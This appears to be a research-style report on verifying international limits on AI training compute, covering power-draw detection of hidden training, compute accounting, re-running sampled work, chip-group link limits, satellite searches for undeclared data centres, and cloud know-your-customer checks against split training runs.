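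On the test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes among the permitted inference. The detector found all 188 that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds. For 47 of them, the alarm was already on when the episode began, presumably because it had not yet switched off after the previous one. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, its highest scores for permitted work slightly overlapped its lowest scores for training. Kimpson also used only one small model, with 168 million weights.

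### From one window to a whole facility

Even low error rates produce many false alarms because a verifier has to apply the test many times. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so an error rate of 1 per cent per window would produce about three false alarms a day at a compliant facility. At 3.06 per cent per 30-second window, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would wrongly flag about 3,000 of 100,000 compliant chips at any moment. In their data, 97 per cent of flags were correct, but only about 25 per cent would be if one window in 100 were training.

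One alarm per 8.8 hours on each of 100,000 chips comes to about 11,000 an hour. This figure is uncertain, because Kimpson's chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours and ran inference for only 29 minutes. It set off no alarms in those 29 minutes, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour across the facility.

A large training run affects many chips at once, so a verifier would count alarms across all the chips rather than investigate each one. Kimpson's results suggest that an idle chip shows a false alarm at most about 0.1 per cent of the time. If that also held for busy chips, about 100 of 100,000 would be showing a false alarm at any moment, and that number would typically vary by about 10. By Currie's formula for cases where the usual number of false alarms is well established, the verifier could then reliably detect a hidden run on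 as few as 36 chips. But the formula requires the false alarms to be independent, and a software update that changed how every chip serves requests could set off thousands together. Nobody has yet tested the method on more than one chip.

### Adding up a day's evidence

Evidence also accumulates over time. Kimpson and colleagues applied a sequential test, like the one described earlier, to their simulated facility. They compare each five-minute window with 5,000 windows of permitted activity. If a share p of those score at least as high, they multiply a running total by

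1 / (2√p)

A window in the top 1 per cent multiplies the total by 5, and one near the middle multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm goes off if the total reaches 1,000. For a compliant facility the multiplier averages 1, so the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days of compliance, the alarm went off three times. A verifier who restarted the test every morning would get a false alarm from each facility every two or three years, instead of three a day.

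Obvious training still triggers the alarm quickly. Each window that outscores all 5,000 comparison windows multiplies the total by 35, so two such windows, or ten minutes of training, are enough to trigger it.

Disguising training lowers the detection rate, but the operator needs considerably more compute to produce the same model. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried hid 73 per cent of five-minute windows. The day-long test still flagged 44 per cent of these runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13 per cent would have gone undetected however long the test ran, because their windows looked too much like permitted ones for the total to grow. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also did worse against disguises it had not been trained on, detecting between 43 and 87 per cent of the hardest ones. Both studies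 tested only disguises that the researchers devised themselves, and Kimpson and colleagues measured the extra compute only on a very small model. A well-funded state might find a disguise that works better or needs less compute.

The simulated runs began when the test did. If a facility complied for a day before it started training, the running total would shrink, and even obvious training would then typically take about an hour and a half to trigger the alarm unless the verifier restarted the test.

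Pooling observations does not correct a systematic error. If a compliant facility's lawful work has a regular pattern that resembles training, more observation makes a false alarm more likely.

### Lawful work with the same rhythm

Several lawful activities have this kind of rhythm. An operator may run a model through a large set of test questions, or process millions of documents overnight, with many chips working in step. Scientific simulations also repeat the same calculation many times. The hardware can produce a rhythm too. Kimpson and colleagues measured one chip whose power controller caused a cycle of about two to three seconds whenever the load varied.

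They tested five loads that do not train a model but have a similar power pattern, including a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI, customer requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a power controller. Three classifiers, which used more information than the path score alone, flagged each load as training in at least 97 per cent of recordings. Better analysis of the same readings cannot solve this, because any test based on power will flag two jobs equally often if they produce the same pattern of power use. A verifier can catalogue the regular patterns that a facility's hardware produces, as gravitational-wave researchers do with their detectors, but this requires access to the hardware.

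Finer measurements separate some of these cases. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current drawn by one H200 chip ten million times a second. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in their classifier's training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update at the end of each step, when the chip briefly draws less power because memory speed limits the operation. Inference has no such update, so checking for one rules out most lawful work that resembles training. A speed test that calculates the updates and discards them would still look like training.

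Greater sensitivity to disguised training can also cause more false alarms. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published data and applied them to his own recordings. The version trained only on undisguised work flagged 2.4 per cent of ordinary prompt reading as training, but missed every instance of one form of disguised training. The version also trained on disguised examples caught that form, but flagged all of the prompt reading, so an inspector using it on a busy chatbot service would get constant false alarms.

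Training can also resemble inference, because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time generating answers, with the same software used to serve customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that generation took 49 to 58 per cent of an average training step. Kimpson and colleagues' simulation does not include reinforcement learning, which makes up a growing part of the work on new models.

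Lawful equipment can hide the rhythm altogether. The power company Southern Company limits oscillations in a data centre's load to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, where the training signal appears. A 100-megawatt training job whose power use drops by 30 per cent at every exchange would exceed that limit unless the operator smoothed the load. NVIDIA sells power supplies for this purpose, with built-in energy storage that charges while the chips wait and discharges while they calculate. When the storage is inside the racks, one meter at the edge of the building is not enough, but the verifier can measure the power between the storage and the chips, or the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge at the same rhythm.

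### When some training is permitted

Few proposals would ban all training, and even the MIRI draft allows runs below 10²² FLOP. The simulated facility included small training runs in its background work, but they barely affected detection because they used only a tenth of the power. If lawful training used a larger share, the detector would raise false alarms.

The rhythm does not show a run's total size. The example building with 1,000 chips needs about seven hours to perform 10²² operations. If the operator uses all the chips for a lawful six-hour experiment, the power readings look the same as those from the first six hours of a forbidden month-long run. The verifier could raise the alarm only if the rhythm continued beyond seven hours, but a laboratory that ran one lawful experiment after another would also set it off. To separate the two cases, the verifier has to know which steps belong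 to the same run and how much computing each run used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how well power readings can limit the amount of computing, which the next section discusses.

### Faulty reference recordings

Kimpson's single-chip method avoids part of the problem that other work can look like training, because an alarm means only that the work differs from what the operator declared. An undeclared scientific simulation is a violation, so the verifier can ask for an explanation without showing that it was training. But the method depends entirely on the reference recordings, and Kimpson tested what happens when they are wrong.

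The detector uses the first part of the recordings to learn what permitted work looks like. The alarm level is the score that 5 per cent of the windows in the second part exceed. The table shows how the method behaved with different faults.

| Fault in the reference recordings | Alarms during permitted work | Hidden training |
|---|---|---|
| None | One in 8.8 hours | All 188 episodes found |
| Idle time and prompt reading missing from both parts | On for 99.97% of idle time | Most episodes began with the alarm already on |
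| Idle time missing from the first part but present in the second | None | All 188 episodes missed |
| Training makes up about 5% of the second part | Fewer than with no fault | Hardest form to detect missed completely |
| Training makes up 7% of the first part | Fewer than with no fault | Ordinary full training missed completely |

In the second row, the verifier can tell that something is wrong because the alarm is almost always on. The failures in the last three rows are harder to notice because the detector raises fewer false alarms than before, so it seems to work better.

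A little forbidden work is enough to cause a silent failure. The second part of Kimpson's reference lasted 28 minutes, or 340 windows. Adding 18 windows of training, a minute and a half, brought training to 5 per cent of the total. The alarm level is the score that 5 per cent of windows exceed, so it rose into the range of the training scores. The contamination need not be deliberate. In the third row nobody had recorded any training, and the inspectors' only mistake was to leave idle time out of one part.

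Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and make sure no training happens during them. Similarly, verifiers who compare a nuclear weapon with a template must first establish that the template is a genuine warhead. Kimpson also recommends recording on several days. When he used a reference of only a few minutes from a single day, it flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days.

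The verifier can also run known training on the chip and check that the detector flags it. This exposes the fault in the third row, where the detector flagged only 0.17 per cent of known training, but not the fault in the fourth, where it flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training but missed the form that most resembled permitted work. The test run therefore has to be as hard to recognise as the training that an operator might hide, so inspectors need realistic examples of disguised training even though the detector learns only from permitted work.

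## Can all the computing in a declared facility be accounted for?

A verifier who cannot reliably recognise forbidden work by its power signature can use compute accounting instead. The operator declares every workload, and the verifier re-runs a random sample to check that the declared work took place. The declared total must also match what the facility could have computed, because if declared work fills all the chips' time, none is left for a secret training run.

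The verifier needs to compare the declared work with the total chip time and also check a sample of the declared records. If an operator leaves secret work out of the declaration, the sample can't include it, but some chip time will be unaccounted for. The operator can invent records to make the total balance, but the sample may then include one of them.

### Plutonium that sticks to the equipment

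Nuclear inspectors have kept accounts of this kind for decades. At a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result should be zero but seldom is, because every measurement has some error and some material sticks to the equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judges a discrepancy against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. Its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) puts this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. In 1977, an advisory group proposed numerical goals for detecting such amounts, but as provisional guidelines rather than requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely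 Detection*.

These amounts are small compared with what a large plant handles. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1 per cent when inspectors balance the plutonium accounts of such a plant. For a full year's output, that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. By Currie's formula, a verifier who balanced the accounts once a year could reliably detect only losses of about 260 kilograms or more. Inspectors therefore balance the accounts more often and use cameras, seals and instruments inside the plant.

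A smaller Japanese plant at Tokai, which made plutonium fuel for reactors, had a discrepancy of about 70 kilograms by 1994. The operator said the plutonium had settled as dust in the sealed boxes where workers handled it, but instruments outside the boxes could not measure the dust accurately enough to confirm this. The operator spent about $100 million removing the old boxes, recovering the plutonium and installing new equipment, and by late 1996 it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kilograms. The plutonium had probably been there all along, but for years nobody could show it. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that governments should forbid commercial plants of this kind unless there are highly credible assurances against diversion.

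### One per cent of a data centre

A large data centre has the same problem of scale. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. A 1 per cent accounting error would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the European threshold. The MIRI draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about 0.08 per cent of the facility's yearly total. One significant quantity of plutonium is a similar share of Rokkasho's yearly plutonium. The draft's lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, is less than 0.001 per cent of the data centre's yearly total.

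Computing is also harder to audit afterwards. The operator at Tokai could take the boxes apart and weigh what was inside, but a chip that trained a secret model looks the same a month later as one that was idle. The verifier therefore has to take measurements or secure records while the work is going on.

Counting the hours in which chips were active is fairly easy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, suggests metering the electricity supplied to each server, with seals and cameras to guard against tampering. Working out how much computing the chips did in those hours is much harder, because a chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent.

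One of their solutions is to assume that the operator ran the declared work about as efficiently as anyone could:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose the operator of the 100,000 chips is honest and achieves 40 per cent utilisation, but the verifier assumes 45 per cent. The declared work then accounts for only 89 per cent of the chip-hours, and the rest would be enough for a secret run of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent and the operator secretly achieves 45, the operator can hide a run of that size while the declared work still appears to account for all the chip-hours. An error of five percentage points in the assumed utilisation therefore represents more computing than the American threshold. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, which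 would reduce false alarms but would also mean sharing technology with a rival.

Another solution is for the verifier to estimate the number of operations from power readings and compare it with the declared total. The two can differ for innocent reasons, such as the repeated calculations that save memory during training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The verifier could cap the ratio between the two figures. Banning repeated calculations would make training considerably less efficient, but it would hardly affect inference, which does not normally use them.

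### How much hidden work a power reading allows

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much secret computing a verifier could miss when reading a chip's power use. They assumed that the meter was perfect and that the declared work really ran.

The same energy total can come from a small number of operations or a much larger one, because operations differ in how much energy they use. On an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, the most detailed number format tested took 13.5 times as much energy per operation as the simplest. The values being multiplied made a difference of almost a factor of two, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. The chip's voltage can add a further factor of about 1.5, though this was estimated rather than measured.

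An operator can exploit this by running the declared work cheaply while the verifier has to allow for its being expensive, and spending the difference on secret work. The overhead, meaning the power a chip draws without computing, is uncertain too. The most that the operator can hide is

hidden operations = [(r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE] / r_hidden

Here D is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each could have used, ΔE is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. β is the largest amount of hidden work that meets both conditions, divided by the number of operations the chip could perform at full speed in the declared number format.

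For example, an A100 can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a 16-bit format. Suppose the declared work takes up 42 per cent of that. Each declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the verifier's uncertainty about the declared work is about 143 joules a second. The overhead adds another 41 joules. A hidden operation in an 8-bit format can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so 184 joules are enough for about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ of them, and β is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This is the worst case, because declaring less work leaves less uncertainty to exploit and declaring more leaves less free time on the chip.

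The calculation assumes the operator has every advantage at once, which may be impossible in practice. In an experiment, Kimpson, Baker and Graham hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity in a run that, within normal variation, used no more energy than one with no hidden work. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

β falls when the verifier can narrow one of the uncertain quantities in the formula. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

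| What the verifier knows or assumes | Which uncertainty it reduces | β |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | Part of the declared work's energy cost | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it at a known clock speed | Most of the rest of that cost | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two language-model workloads tested | How cheaply hidden operations can run | 0.071 |
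| The chip was active throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | Part of the overhead | 0.059 |

The largest proportional fall in β, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about the cheat, not from the verifier's measurements. The assumption raises the minimum energy of a hidden operation from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules, so the same spare energy is enough for only a fifth as many operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham do not claim that all useful computing needs that much energy. If the verifier drops this assumption and keeps the others, β is 0.28. Re-running the work also helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip, which is closely tied to its voltage, and no method of checking the clock speed from outside is ready for use. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, β stays at about 1.

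All these figures come from A100s tested one at a time, with energy readings from the chip's own counter, and nobody has extended the calculation to a whole facility. If β were 0.059 for the 100,000 H100s, about 1.8 × 10²⁶ hidden operations could go undetected in a year's power readings. Power readings can reveal that a declaration is badly wrong, but they are far too imprecise to account for a facility's computing to within 10²⁵ FLOP.

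### Re-running a sample

Re-execution tests whether the declared work is real. The verifier picks records at random, repeats the computation and compares the results. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that a sample of k records includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that a sample of 3,200 conversations would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who falsified 0.1 per cent of all its conversations. For a model with 100 billion active weights, re-running that sample takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a trivial amount. If all records were about the same size, a sample of about 370,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false record, even if the false records covered only 10²² FLOP of the large facility's year. The example building with 1,000 chips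 could re-run that sample in about 20 minutes.

Sampling works best when a correct re-run gives exactly the same answer, but often it doesn't. Chips round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that these differences can accumulate until even a correct re-run fails to match. Verifiers could accept small differences, as the scheme in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does for checking fine-tuning and inference. But the operator can then hide information in the permitted differences. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that the operator of a facility with 200,000 chips could smuggle out about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to transfer a very large model in under three days.

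Cankaya found that most of the apparent randomness in inference is avoidable. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when the chip type, software, model, division of work among chips and number of requests handled together (the batch size) were all the same. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduced the rounding of four Nvidia chip models on ordinary processors, so the verifier may not need the operator's hardware. Exact matching can also reveal some undeclared work, because adding extra requests to a batch often changes the rounding of the declared answers. But this effect can vanish for long prompts, and some newer software, including that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4, gives the same answers whatever the batch size. To detect undeclared work this way, a verifier might have to require software whose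 rounding depends on the batch size.

These results do not cover training, whose extra steps more often use routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. To check a training run, the verifier repeats the steps between two consecutive saved copies of the weights. The operator could try to pass this test with code that appears to train the model but copies in weights prepared elsewhere. Baker and colleagues recommend that the verifier insist on random starting weights and a random order of training data, and check that each saved copy has memorised the data it saw most recently. Researchers have done little testing of these defences. A random data order is also impossible when the model generates its own training data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning.

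A record can also give accurate results but overstate how much computing took place. The operator might calculate an answer once and declare it ten times, or declare a program full of pointless steps that the chips never performed. Baker and colleagues consider the pointless steps harder to detect. In both cases, the false work fills the chip time that the operator used for something else, so the declared total matches the time available and the re-run succeeds.

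The verifier doesn't have to trust the operator's word, but both sides have to trust the place where the re-running happens, because it will handle secret code, model weights and customers' conversations. Neither side should be able to tamper with it. The operator also has to commit to the records before learning which ones the verifier will check. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable into the facility to compute a short fingerprint of all traffic, so the operator cannot rewrite the records later. They have designed the device but not built it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that partial re-running of training would be ready in one to five years.

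### Logs that the chips keep

If chips kept reliable logs, the verifier would not have to infer the amount of computing from electricity use. Baker and colleagues describe a chip that starts only with approved software. The software checks the operator's description of each job, including whether it is training or inference, and signs a certificate. A secure counter on the chip records how many certificates it has issued, so the operator cannot delete one without detection.

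A related design puts a separate processor in a sealed case next to the AI chip to issue receipts for the data that the chip processed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges as an open problem that material the operator presents as ordinary training data may contain the results of a large computation done elsewhere, which no receipt would record.

On-chip logs could prove more than any other method here, but they require the most trust. A chip's designer or manufacturer could build in a hidden way to falsify them, and rival governments will not easily trust each other's suppliers. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and comparing them with the published design.

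The activity counters on today's chips are not secure enough for this, because the operator's software can falsify their readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. In November 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* said that the necessary protected counters and monitoring software did not yet exist.

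### Limits on the links between groups of chips

A verifier can also make large secret training runs impractical by limiting how fast groups of chips inside the facility can exchange data. Chips that train a model together exchange a lot of data, while separate groups of chips that serve customers exchange very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inference needs about 85 kilobytes a second between groups and training needs about 13.1 megabytes a second, roughly 150 times as much. A cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second would let inference continue but slow the exchange of training data about a hundredfold.

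Such a limit makes the group, instead of the whole facility, the largest unit that can easily train a model, though it does not show what any chip computed. A group of 100 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the limit would protect the European threshold well even if nobody accounted for the computing. But the group could reach the MIRI ban's threshold of 10²⁴ operations in under ten months, and 10²² in three days.

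Link limits reveal the least about the operator's business, because inspectors need to check only the cables and network equipment, not the code or data. But inspectors must also be sure that no hidden connection bypasses the equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates link limits as feasible within a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious. It describes external limits as a near-term option but limits built into chips as speculative.

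Newer training methods need less communication, so a limit on traffic has to be strict. One proposal, which came out of a US government request for comments, would keep traffic outside an approved group below 1 gigabyte a second. *SPICE* (2026), a training method for slow connections, ran at nearly full speed with an eighth of that, which casts doubt on the proposed limit. However, the test used eight chips and models with at most 551 million weights, and larger models have more data to exchange. The test also allowed a thousand times more traffic than the 1-megabit cap, so it gives little evidence about whether that cap would work.

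## Can undeclared sites and split-up training runs be found and traced?

Power meters and compute accounts work only in buildings that the verifier knows about. To avoid them, an operator could train in an undeclared building, or rent chips from several cloud companies and split the run among those companies.

An undeclared site adds very little to a country's ordinary electricity use. China generates roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, or about 1,100 gigawatts on average, and a 100-megawatt data centre would take about 0.01 per cent of that. With each H100 drawing an average of 1.4 kilowatts, as before, the site could run about 70,000 of them. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second assumed in earlier examples, they would reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in

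10²⁶ / (70,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁶ seconds

or about six weeks.

If 100 megawatts is the site's peak draw, not its average, fewer chips fit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 per cent to the servers' rated power for other computing equipment, then usually 20 to 40 per cent for cooling and the rest of the building. That leaves room for about 49,000 to 57,000 H100s, which would need seven to eight and a half weeks. Newer chips need less power for the same work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has the computing power of about 1.02 million H100s and 824 megawatts of IT power (the power that reaches the computers). At that ratio, 57 megawatts of IT power would do the work of 70,000 H100s.

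National electricity totals could not reveal a 100-megawatt site. A forecast of China's consumption accurate to within 1 per cent could still be off by as much as 11 gigawatts, enough to power more than a hundred such sites. But an extra 100 megawatts would stand out at a single substation, because it is more than a small city uses. The verifier therefore has to examine individual parts of the grid or find the building some other way.

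### What gives a building away

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and large data centres remove that heat with equipment that satellites can photograph. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this equipment becomes harder to spot as a site gets smaller. It assumes about 1 kilowatt per H100 or equivalent. The times in the table assume the same chip speed as before.

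| H100s or equivalent | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9½ months | 79 years |

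A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small would look unusual, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They caution that their 10-megawatt figure depends on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

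If the figure is right, satellites are a useful check on a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a site small enough to avoid detection would need more than nine months to reach it. They are of little use for enforcing the MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because a site a tenth as large could reach that threshold in a month.

A classifier also has to avoid flagging ordinary buildings. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, a search of a million large buildings would produce about 1,000 false alarms, probably far more than there are undeclared data centres.

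Some of the false alarms would probably be cryptocurrency mines, which use computers to earn digital money. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. That averages 75 megawatts a site, close to the size of the undeclared data centre in the example. Like a data centre, a mine draws steady power and needs a substation and a lot of cooling. Epoch AI looks for those two features and for rows of backup generators, which miners often don't install because an outage loses them only some income. But Epoch AI also finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup power than they need for full operation, so missing generators are weak evidence of a mine. An inspector inside the building could usually identify a mine quickly, because most mining machines contain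 chips that can only mine.

Infrared cameras can show whether a building is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature hardly changes through the day, though a mine would show the same pattern. It also suggests using geophysical instruments to detect underground construction. According to the paper, satellite photographs are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

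Mines and steadily running factories can also look like data centres in utility records, which a verifier can see only if the utilities cooperate. Still, a 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at only 335 to 1,325 worldwide. That is probably an undercount, but even with the mines and factories added, a verifier could investigate a list of that length case by case. A site drawing 0.1 megawatts, however, would be one among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

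Permits often provide more detail than photographs. American operators normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and local governments put many of these permits online. They can include the number and capacity of the generators, the owner's name and sometimes blueprints. But practice varies between countries, and a government that is hiding a data centre has no reason to publish its permits.

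A verifier could also look for undeclared sites by tracking chip sales, which doesn't require seeing a building. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory they need, so the verifier could follow new chips from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could reduce the remaining 4.5 million to around a million, which would still be enough for 14 sites with 70,000 chips each. To rule out one such site, the verifier would have to account for all but about 0.35 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips.

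Baker and colleagues would also use records from the suppliers of other specialised components, and inspect suspect sites. They think whistleblowers could expose a violation even if the developer used many small sites, because people can notice something wrong at a site of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

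### What Epoch AI's survey finds and misses

Epoch AI's survey of large AI data centres is the best public record of what these methods can do. It began in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It now covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent.

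The 46 per cent figure doesn't show how often Epoch AI's methods would find a concealed site. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, then uses satellite images to confirm and measure them. It concentrates on large American sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so much of what is missing may be in buildings that nobody has tried to hide. Epoch AI also warns that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts, and that these could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

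A small hint can make a data centre much easier to find. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of that county, instead of the whole country, for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

Once Epoch AI has located a site, it can estimate the site's IT power fairly well. It counts the cooling units and their fans, uses manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat they can remove, and calculates the IT power from that. For a Google building in Omaha with seven towers of two fans each, it estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site that it puts at 100 megawatts would usually have between 71 and 140.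 With about 70,000 H100s per 100 megawatts, a site in that range could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly four to eight weeks, so the error would hardly affect a decision to inspect it.

Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are a more serious problem, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Some sites well above 10 megawatts may therefore lack the sign that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

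### A known building with unknown tenants

Finding a data centre does not reveal who uses it. AI developers rent much of their computing power, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangements for a particular site are often secret. Citing a White House statement, Ryan Fedasiuk, a researcher at an American think tank, told Hindustan Times in November 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. A satellite image could have shown the data centre, but not that Moonshot was using it.

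Sales figures leave the same gap, because they identify only the buyer, who may rent the chips to anyone. Singapore accounted for nearly 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI developer is headquartered there. Fedasiuk takes this as a sign of how much computing Chinese companies obtain through the region, but he concedes that the exact amount is hard to assess.

Cloud companies can more easily identify the user because they have to bill their customers. A know-your-customer rule, like those banks follow, would require them to check who a customer is before renting out a large amount of computing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed applying this rule above a set number of operations. Cloud companies would also keep records and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. *Governing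 Through the Cloud* argues that providers mostly already have the data to tell how much computing a job used and whether it was large-scale training or inference, without reading confidential information. In June 2026, CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* still described a "glaring gap" in American oversight of cloud operations that matter to national security.

### Adding up the pieces of a split run

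A developer could keep every job below a reporting threshold by splitting up a training run. It might train with one provider, save the weights and continue with another, or train in several places at once and combine the results from time to time. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to "structuring" in finance, where criminals split a large payment into small ones that banks do not have to report.

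They propose that providers first compare each job's total operations, operations per second and the speed at which its servers exchange data with set limits. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds one or two counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would set the limit on total operations at 10²⁴, so that the check also picks up pieces of a split-up run that are a hundredth the size of the threshold.

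The next step is to add up each customer's potential training jobs across all providers. The total includes consecutive jobs, and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. Inspectors then look at any customer whose total exceeds the legal threshold, or whose combined computing speed could train a frontier model within three or four years.

Suppose a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into ten consecutive jobs with ten providers. Each provider sees only 10²⁵, but the total reaches the threshold. If the developer used 1,000 jobs of 10²³ instead, each would be below the limit of 10²⁴. However, 70,000 H100s perform 10²³ operations in about an hour, so the speed of the jobs would still reveal them. Staying under the speed limit would take three years or more, and Seferis and Fist argue that the model would be out of date by then. They also argue that disguising a job with fake traffic offers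 little protection, because the run still needs the same operations, speed and exchange of data.

Such a sensitive test will produce many false alarms. To prevent anyone from reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in under three years, the speed limit must be about 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 2,600 H100s. A company that serves a popular chatbot uses far more than that every day. Even the 1,000-chip building in the earlier example performs 10²⁴ operations of lawful inference in a month, which makes it a potential training site. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because they expect only a few companies to be large enough to attract them. But the world's 20 million frontier chips would be enough for more than 7,000 customers with 2,600 each. Inspectors would need a quick way to clear most of them, such as the methods described earlier for declared sites.

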